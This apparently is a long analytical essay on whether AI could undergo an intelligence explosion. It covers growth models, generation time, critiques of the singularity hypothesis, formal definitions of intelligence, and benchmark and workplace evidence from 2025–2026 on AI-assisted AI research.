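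In this equation, all growth faster than exponential ends in an asymptote. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this is not true of every equation. His counterexample is d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*. Starting again from 2, *A* is about 7 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It eventually outgrows every exponential, but it is finite on every date. Growth of this kind could occur if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the others multiplied, because they could learn from one another's work. Kurzweil preferred this equation for much the same reason, and found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

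Ord also gives a general test for whether *A* reaches infinity in finite time. If d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), the time *A* takes to grow from its starting value to infinity is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) over that range. For *f*(*A*) = *A*², starting from 2, the integral is 1/2, so the asymptote is at six months. For *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, the integral diverges, but so slowly that it is easy to mistake for a convergent one.

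Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes an AI system's ability will become infinite. Something will break the pattern first, just as crowding ends a population's exponential growth. But an equation with an asymptote could still describe part of the process better than an exponential does, perhaps over many orders of magnitude, and growth during that part might be enough to take machines far beyond human ability.

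### Why generation time matters

The equations above assume that every gain in ability helps immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one turn of this loop the generation time, and his most important result is a condition on this time.

If the generation time is fixed, or shrinks but never falls below some minimum, there can be no asymptote, however large the gains. Only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. For an asymptote, the generation time has to approach zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a quarter, and so on, for a total of two years. If each generation doubles *A*, or even just adds 1 to it, *A* passes every finite number before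 the two years are over.

Even if the time per generation shrinks towards zero, infinitely many generations may not fit into a finite time. If the generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit. It takes 83 generations to fill five years and more than 12,000 to fill ten.

The idea of ever shorter generations goes back to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. He imagined AI taking over the work of keeping Moore's law going. Whenever computers doubled in speed, the artificial researchers would think twice as fast and need half as long for the next doubling. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and notes that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster without becoming cleverer, or the reverse.

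Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can take just seconds to rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions, but that software is a small part of what makes the system capable, so the gains would soon run out. Designing a better training method takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades.

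A minimum generation time would rule out an asymptote, but progress could still be fast. Suppose that the generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, and then 1/4 every time after that, and that each doubles *A*. After two years *A* is 16 times its starting size, and it then grows sixteenfold every year. Ord considers a similar path plausible, in which progress speeds up while AI takes over more of the research and generation times fall, then continues as a much faster exponential, and finally levels off. He adds that progress could be dangerously fast even if AI only made research ten times as fast, so that a decade of progress happened each year. Good and Vinge's arguments require machines to leave people far behind before anyone could react, which sixteenfold growth a year might well do without an asymptote.

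It would be useful to know early on which kind of growth is under way. The table shows why this is hard.

| Time | d*A*/d*t* = √*A* | d*A*/d*t* = *A* | d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A* | d*A*/d*t* = *A*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.1 | asymptote |
| 1 year | 3.7 | 5.4 | 6.6 | |
| 2 years | 5.8 | 14.8 | 168 | |
| 3 years | 8.5 | 40 | 1.1 million | |

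For the first eight months, *A* log *A* produces less growth than the plain exponential, though it later far exceeds it. With noisy measurements, nobody could tell the second, third and fourth columns apart after half a year. Ord concludes more generally that, without strong assumptions about the equation, data from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because that depends on the behavior of the whole curve. Even rising growth rates are poor evidence of an asymptote. If *A* grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but never reach an asymptote.

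### Whether the gains would keep coming

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected machines to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He accepted more of Chalmers's argument than most critics do, but thought its most important part, the intelligence explosion, improbable.

Walsh first objects to arguments from speed, on the grounds that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This is a fair objection to inferring intelligence from the price of computing, but it does little to weaken Solomonoff's argument, because his artificial researchers can already do the job. A competent chip designer who thinks twice as fast would finish sooner, at least with the parts of the work that are thinking.

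Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be the tipping point. Copernicus and Darwin taught people that they are less special than they supposed, and he sees no obvious reason why runaway growth should begin just above their level. One reply is that humans are special because only they can design intelligence. Walsh says this assumes what it is meant to prove, since people may not be intelligent enough to start an explosion. He's right that nobody has shown that they are. But the argument requires only that machines can do the work of AI researchers, not that human intelligence is special. That threshold is near the human level only because humans have been doing the work. Chalmers even allows that a machine well below human level overall could start the process if it was good enough at improving itself.

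Walsh's favourite objection is that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. By 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech and images, but this had not improved the learning algorithms, which people still had to refine by hand. Similarly, people can learn a new skill fairly easily but find it very hard to become better at learning in general, and average scores on intelligence tests have risen only slowly over a century.

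Walsh's objection was strong in 2016 but is much weaker now. A speech recogniser cannot improve learning algorithms because it cannot program, but language models can program. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) is sceptical of an explosion but notes that the AI system AlphaEvolve has proposed and tested changes to algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. Another system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, repeatedly modifies its own coding software, and some of the modifications make it better at making further ones. The remaining part of Walsh's objection is the doubt that systems good at refining existing methods will become good at finding new ones.

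The argument from diminishing returns has held up better. Walsh observes that AI projects often make quick progress at first and then struggle. If each generation improves on the last by half as much as the generation before it did, a machine could improve itself infinitely often without ever doubling its intelligence. This is the same arithmetic that let infinitely many generations fit into two years, applied to the gains instead of the times. In Ord's model, an asymptote requires that the times shrink quickly and the gains do not. Gains can diminish and still add up to more than any limit, as the series 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... does, so a critic has to show that returns diminish quickly, not just that they diminish.

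Walsh thinks there may also be hard limits, set by physics or by the difficulty of the problems. For example, no improvement in hardware makes an undecidable problem decidable. But people can't solve such problems either, so these limits would not prevent machines from surpassing us. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that the human brain is close to what physics allows. Walsh also sees no reason to think it is, but he sees no more reason to think the limit is far above us. Ord adds that the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or available training data might each stop progress well short of what physics permits.

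In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this claim rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, has overcome the case for scepticism. Chalmers's careful definitions clarify the proportionality thesis, but only evidence about how research works can show that it is likely.

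Some of that evidence favours Thorstad. In many fields new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Ord notes that the chip industry has needed more and more researchers to sustain the exponential growth of Moore's law. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones built this effect into a model of growth in which the rate of progress depends on the number of researchers. Doubling the researchers less than doubles the rate, because they get in one another's way, and each discovery makes the next one harder. With a fixed number of researchers, progress in this model is slower than exponential.

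This result might not hold for AI researchers, because their discoveries can increase their own number. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2026), whose model Ord describes, suppose that AI can do research as well as people and that its research makes AI more efficient. If a model needs half as much computing power as before, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it. In Jones's model, by contrast, the number of researchers grows only if the population does. Adding this effect to Jones's equation gives *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, where *λ* is 1 if researchers never duplicate one another's work and smaller if they do, and *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, *r* is 1.2 and growth heads for an asymptote. If *β* is 0.8 instead, *r* is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

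So an explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find, provided the supply of artificial researchers grows fast enough to compensate. Ord's point about generation time applies to this model too, since a more efficient AI system can add researchers only once it exists. He also notes that the model describes a growing workforce, not growing intelligence. An actual explosion might be more powerful, because the machines could also put some of their effort into becoming cleverer.

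However large the workforce, AI research also depends on experiments, which need chips. In Jones's equation as Davidson's group uses it, computing power matters only because it runs the artificial researchers. If experiments need computing power too, and no amount of thought can replace them, extra researchers will eventually have to wait for computing power. If experiments take up a fifth of the time between having an idea and knowing whether it works, even infinitely fast thinkers could make research only five times as fast. The part of a process that does not speed up limits the speed of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

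There are decent replies to the objection that computing power will limit progress. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to run experiments as well as AI researchers, so a team that halves the computation needed to train a model can run twice as many tests on the same chips. Clever researchers can also replace some large experiments with small ones, though methods that work on a small model sometimes fail on a large one. If companies have to test their ideas at full scale, and full scale keeps growing, computing power will remain a bottleneck. New chips would relieve it, but factories take years to build. The disagreement is about how far thinking can substitute for experiments, and it is hard to settle from past evidence because research labour and computing power were growing together.

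### AI research by AI

When Walsh and Chalmers were writing, people could only speculate about whether AI would help to build better AI. Now AI companies measure it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models efficiently for users. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI maintains that humans are "still central to AI development".

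Progress from 23% to 46% in seven months is very fast, but 46% is still a long way from a closed loop. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go less than twice as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, since agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone. Agents need more help with longer tasks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company had also acquired much more computing power, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the agents.

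Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that by May the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that went into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also asks every new model to make the code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025 the best model made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These results show later models getting much better at work that goes into making models, but the assignment is a small, tidy version of real research, so they don't mean that Anthropic now trains its large models 52 times as fast.

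The company also had a group of agents carry out a whole research project on whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, for about $18,000 in computing costs. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result of these small experiments did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

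The most direct measurement comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. According to a summary by the blogger invertedpassion in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), METR found that the company's rate of progress in AI research and development had roughly doubled since October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI. This is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help more.

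In November 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) listed recursive self-improvement as "unobserved" and said that the record contained "exactly zero instances" of what Good had described. If recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build its successors, this is now false. It is still true that nobody has observed a machine improving itself indefinitely without human direction, which is what El Louadi mainly had in mind.

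El Louadi also argued that progress was becoming more expensive. Spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while annual gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The rising cost is a problem for anyone who predicts an explosion. The exam scores are poor evidence, though, because gains have to shrink as models approach 100%. OpenAI's 46% has the same limitation, since it can double only once more, whatever happens to the underlying ability.

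A loop that speeds up research can still fall well short of an explosion. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 employees, the median researcher estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much as they could without it, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR found that the rate of progress had doubled. These figures have different baselines and aren't directly comparable, but the gains seem to shrink as the measure gets closer to actual progress. Amdahl's law would predict this, and Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code.

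Forecasters who expect an explosion soon often rely on METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Anthropic says that the horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, which looks like growth faster than exponential. But Ord points out that an infinite horizon would only mean that the system never failed at the kinds of task in the test, not that it was generally intelligent. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI had measured and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

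People still choose what to work on. To test models' research judgement, Anthropic went back to 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour and asked models what they would have done next. In April 2026, a judge, itself a version of Claude, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But in another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

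Klainerman thinks this gap will last. Current systems pursue objectives that people give them, and he doubts that any such process leads to a new theory. "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" he asks. Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through such leaps. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Anthropic is probably right that this kind of work can improve AI a great deal. Klainerman's doubt matters more in the long run, because if routine improvements run out, a loop that can make only those will stall until somebody has a new idea.

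The evidence so far is compatible with every column of the table above except perhaps the last. A single doubling in the rate of progress could be the beginning of an explosion, or it could be most of the speedup that this round of automation will produce. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, which would be more informative than release dates. Companies have been releasing models more often lately, but they can do that by shipping smaller improvements. The evidence for an explosion would be much stronger if the time between a model and the successor it helped to build kept falling while the improvement from one to the next held steady or grew.

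## Whether intelligence is a single quantity that can be surpassed

Kurzweil's projections and the equations for an intelligence explosion both treat intelligence as a quantity that can grow. Kurzweil multiplies human intelligence by a billion, and the equations use *A* for whatever measure of ability one prefers. Some critics think *A* doesn't stand for anything, because the thesis rests on a confused notion of intelligence. They disagree about what the confusion is, so a good reply to one may not answer the others. Kevin Kelly thinks futurists treat many abilities as one. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thinks they treat intelligence as something inside a single brain. Adriana Braga, a media scholar in Rio de Janeiro, and Robert Logan, a physicist in Toronto, think futurists leave out most of what makes people intelligent.

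### Kelly's attack on the ladder

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, another post on The Technium, Kelly objects to treating intelligence as a ladder, with small animals on the low rungs, people higher up, and machines about to climb past them. Biologists have given up the same view of evolution. Every living species has three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. If intelligence had a single dimension, Kelly argues, somebody should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus, but nobody can. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is less capable in other ways. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept", and that future machines will be different from us rather than above us.

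This conclusion goes too far. Without a common scale, it may be impossible to say whether a squirrel or a dolphin is cleverer, because each is better at something. But if one mind is better than another at everything, it is superior however one weighs the abilities. Kelly partly allows for this, since he also predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", but that is a prediction about what engineers will build, and it could turn out to be false. He bases it on the engineering rule that a general-purpose device cannot outperform specialised ones. But a family car, which is slower than a racing car and carries less than a lorry, is still faster than a person on foot and carries more. Similarly, a general AI system could be worse than some specialised system at every task and still be better than people at all of them.

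Kelly also says that human minds are stuck in a corner of the space of possible minds. He may well be right, but that would give us little reason to think that human minds are the most intelligent ones possible.

### Chollet and the brain on its own

In a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, a situation and a culture, so nobody can raise it very far by improving a brain alone. He later made a similar argument in an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, where he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real but said that it does not usually lead to an explosion because "no system exists in isolation". If one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. In AI Podcast Clips' *What is Intelligence?*, he criticised the picture of a brain at the top of a pyramid, giving orders to a body.

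The essay also appealed to the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by this, and called the theorem trivial. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky pointed out that the average includes worlds without patterns, where a coin that has come up heads a thousand times is no more likely to do so again. Our world has patterns, and some methods can find more of them than others.

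Yudkowsky's examples are rules for predicting coin tosses. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works well for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of heads as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails, can learn the bias of any coin. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about two thirds. But it can't detect that a coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, which a person would soon spot. Laplace's rule handles more of the patterns that the world contains than the fixed rule does, and a person handles more still, so the three can be ranked by generality even though none is best in every conceivable world.

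Chollet's later position is close to this. Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, but the problems that matter in our universe are not evenly spread across all possible problems. He still argues that human intelligence is less general than it seems. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule.

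Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its built-in knowledge and its experience into new skills, over some range of tasks. Skill alone doesn't count, because engineers can produce as much of it as they like with enough training data. This definition rules out an absolute scale of intelligence, but there can be a scale for the range of tasks people care about, and machines could surpass us on it. Chollet says there is no *a priori* reason to think human efficiency is the upper limit.

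The remaining objection is that intelligence depends on culture and surroundings. Yudkowsky replies that this is also true of chimpanzees, and it did not stop humans from becoming much more capable than them. He also points to the board game Go, which people learn from a tradition built up over centuries. AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human players after playing against itself for three days. Go is a favourable case, though, because its rules determine exactly what follows from each move, and a program can't find out how cells age by playing against itself.

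The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people have had great influence. But he thought that simulating a large population of average people at high speed would accelerate science. Chollet's objection is therefore strong against a single brilliant AI working in isolation, but weaker against thousands of AI systems that have learned from much of what people have written and can use the tools people use. It gives a reason to expect bottlenecks that affect how quickly machines could improve, but no reason to expect machines to stop improving at the human level.

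### What Braga and Logan say is missing

Braga and Logan, in *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes* (2017), list traits they think advocates of the singularity ignore: curiosity, imagination, intuition, emotion, purpose, values, judgement, humour and about a dozen others. They think that all these traits depend on a sense of self, that computers lack one, and that only logic remains without them. They admit they compiled the list subjectively. They wrote partly because they fear people will lower the standard for intelligence until machines can meet it. They restated the argument in *The Singularity Hoax* (2021).

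Defining intelligence this broadly does not determine what machines will be able to do. The computer scientist Paul Rosenbloom helps clarify the disagreement by distinguishing three kinds of intelligence in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023). "Immediate" intelligence is the ability to choose actions that achieve one's goals. "Cumulative" intelligence adds learning over a lifetime. "Full-spectrum" intelligence adds much else that people have, including language, feelings, and purposes that "truly matter" to the one who has them. Braga and Logan mean full-spectrum intelligence. Good's argument needs a machine that can design machines, which seems to require learning, planning and probably language, but not joy. Whether a machine could feel or understand anything is a separate question.

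Braga and Logan write that nobody can "generate new knowledge using logic", and that computers cannot be creative because logic binds them. Their best example is the number zero. They think the Greeks never came up with it because Parmenides had argued that non-being cannot be, while the more practical Hindu mathematicians did invent it. But language models learn from examples rather than deducing everything from rules, so describing them as bound by logic does not fit them well. The claim that logic cannot generate new knowledge is also false as it stands. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and a new proof is new knowledge even though it follows logically from the axioms. Braga and Logan also make a narrower claim, close to Klainerman's doubt, that a machine cannot invent a new framework as Einstein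 did. Solving existing problems does not refute that claim.

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award, said in *AI: Today and Tomorrow*, a 2023 lecture in Vienna, that a "mythology" had developed around the "ultra-intelligence" of machines, according to which they will surpass us and perhaps keep us as pets. He blamed the lack of a clear idea of what intelligence is. He proposed a "replacement test", under which one agent is as intelligent as another at a task if it can successfully take the other's place, by agreed criteria. A machine passes as a driver if it can replace the driver, and a person passes as a cleaning robot if he or she can replace the robot.

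Sifakis adds that it is meaningless to call one system smarter than another without naming the task and the criteria for success. This is reasonable, but he ends the lecture by saying that he does not believe computers can surpass the intelligence of their creators. He names neither a task nor criteria for that comparison, so it is meaningless by his own standard.

### A single number for any agent

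Theorists have a direct answer to the charge that "more intelligent" means nothing, which is to define it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared many definitions by psychologists and concluded that what they share is the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter then turned this into a formula:

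Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*.

The agent, *π*, is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a program or a person at a keyboard. An environment, *μ*, responds to each action with a new observation and a reward. It could be a game, a puzzle or a job, and its rewards determine the goal. The set *E* contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.

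*K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. Every extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Υ therefore measures success across all environments, with the simple ones counting most.

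Legg and Hutter could not give every environment the same weight, because there are infinitely many. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it makes the next one 58. Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should expect 10, so they want a measure that rewards it, on average, for doing so.

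This puts squirrels and dolphins on the same scale, at least in principle, but their order depends on the weights. Suppose there are only two environments, and two agents earn the rewards in the first two columns.

| | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score if X has weight 1/4 and Y has 1/16 | Score if X has weight 1/16 and Y has 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

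Agent A is more intelligent than Agent B if environment X is simpler than environment Y, and less intelligent if Y is simpler. Which environment is simpler depends partly on the programming language used to describe them. Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages changes *K* by at most a fixed amount, and that this amount is small for any reasonable language. But *K* is in the exponent, so a change of 10 bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by about a thousand.

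Researchers also have more basic disagreements about the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance over many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Chollet would count only tasks that matter to people, and thinks looking for an absolute scale is a mistake. No one can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute *K* in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build.

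However, if one agent earns more than another in every environment, it gets the higher score whatever the weights are. So the formula shows that "more intelligent than any human" can have a definite meaning. But if a machine is better at some things and worse at others, as all present ones are, somebody has to decide how much each thing matters.

### Thinking faster and thinking better

If intelligence is success at achieving goals, it is different from speed. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a simulated world full of people. If its owners run the whole simulation on a faster computer, the inhabitants notice nothing, because their thoughts and their surroundings speed up together. To outside observers, they seem to live faster and faster until nobody can follow what they are doing, but they make the same decisions as before and are no more intelligent.

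If only one inhabitant speeds up, that person has more time to think between events and will probably make better decisions. How much better depends on the problem. The best strategy for tic-tac-toe is easy to find, and a player who already follows it gains nothing by thinking a million times faster. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every possible line of play to the end, but no feasible computer could carry it out, so more speed can keep improving a chess player.

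Most intellectual work is presumably more like chess. For today's models, extra thinking time often improves the answers. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task to earn the top score on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It generated almost four times as much text as the median model. If faster chips cut the 45 minutes to 5, the model could give equally good answers sooner or do nine times as much work in the same time. Speed and intelligence are different, but an AI company can to some extent exchange one for the other.

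Intelligence also has a ceiling on the Legg-Hutter measure. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a hypothetical agent that needs infinite computing power. Hutter doubts that people are already close to this ceiling, but says he cannot rule it out. Small gains near the ceiling could still matter, since a tiny advantage could decide every contest between two very capable agents.

He also shows that whether intelligence "explodes" can depend on the units. Suppose a chess program's intelligence, *I*, rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. On the scale 1/(1 − *I*), the program scores 10 when *I* is 0.9 and 100 when *I* is 0.99, and its score goes to infinity as play becomes perfect. This is a mathematical singularity, although the program plays the same games on either scale.

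### An argument that needs no definition

Believers in an intelligence explosion can avoid most of this debate. Hutter remarks that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" the need to define intelligence by arguing about whatever abilities go with it. Yudkowsky argues more bluntly that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and that a similar gap between machines and people would be a legitimate concern. He tells readers to "call it what you like" if they don't want to call it a gap in intelligence.

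The argument then requires only that machines beat people at the tasks that matter, above all AI research. It also meets Sifakis's demand, since the task is AI research and the criterion is whether the resulting systems are more capable.

Much of Braga and Logan's objection is irrelevant to this version, because a machine does not need a sense of humour to design its successor. Their points about judgement and curiosity still apply, because researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking. But people can test that part of the objection, as Anthropic did when it compared its models' suggestions with its researchers' choices. Chollet's bottlenecks also still apply, because better AI researchers would still need chips and experiments.

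Kelly's objection also applies to AI research, which requires many different abilities. OpenAI's agents are much better at some of these than at others, and the weakest can slow progress in the rest. Even if machines became superb at all of them, they would not automatically be superb at medicine or diplomacy. An explosion in AI research would lead to superintelligence only if abilities tend to improve together or the artificial researchers can fix whatever is lacking.

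### What a common factor establishes

Benchmark scores are the best evidence on whether abilities improve together. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its method. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *α* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above should score 88%. The paper's values for *C*, *D* and *α* are those that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

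The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch sets the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch's November 11, 2026 newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That places Fable 5.2 further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the scores don't mean it is 16% more intelligent than GPT-5, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

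For the same reason, the index cannot show whether intelligence is growing exponentially. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had gained a steady 0.55 units a year on their original scale, which is linear growth, and that this corresponds to a doubling every four or five months in the length of task that models can complete, which is exponential growth. When Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that it advances level by level, and that each new level takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms. Kelly considered this almost the opposite of an explosion, but the same progress can fit both descriptions.

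A single number predicts a model's results fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. *Messier* (2026) uses a different collection of tests and ranks 74 models in a similar order to Epoch's, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (identical orders would give 1). So a model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming too. This is evidence against the more extreme version of Kelly's view, in which machines excel in unrelated ways and there is no overall progress.

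These scores could be correlated without having a single cause inside the models. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to be good at swimming and throwing, so a statistician could extract a general factor of fitness from their results. But that factor would not correspond to any single organ, and even the fittest athlete could not survive on Venus. AI scores may be correlated largely because companies add computing power and training data of every kind each year. Cars have also become faster, safer and more efficient over the past fifty years, and nobody attributes this to a single underlying quantity. If machines began to improve themselves only at AI research, their other abilities might not keep up.

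Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully capture an AI system's abilities. They cite an analysis that found a second pattern in the scores, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. They also note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count roughly twice as much. Published scores for the same model can also differ. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 166, presumably because Epoch recalculates the whole scale as new results come in.

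The weight given to each skill matters most when comparing the leading models, because their scores are close. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and in mathematics but behind it in software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues tested models on 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best AI to be most valuable (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, came first on these tasks despite being bad at software engineering, but Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 above it.

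### Scores and work

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index. Epoch also gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that ordinary benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train models for the test. On these staff tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and none of six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

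So two models with the same "general" ability can differ a lot in how useful they are. The October version of the trial had only 11 tasks, so a gap of 17 points amounts to completely failing about two more of them, and the exact figure shouldn't be given much weight. But GPT-6 Astra had also scored 65% in October, before its successor placed higher on the index, so a rise on the index does not guarantee better work.

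The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to Sifakis's replacement test. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, which was only five points behind on Epoch's index. These figures count separate projects, so they require no theory of intelligence and no common scale. They count against the view that machines can do well only on artificial tests, but on most of the projects the best agent still could not replace the professional.

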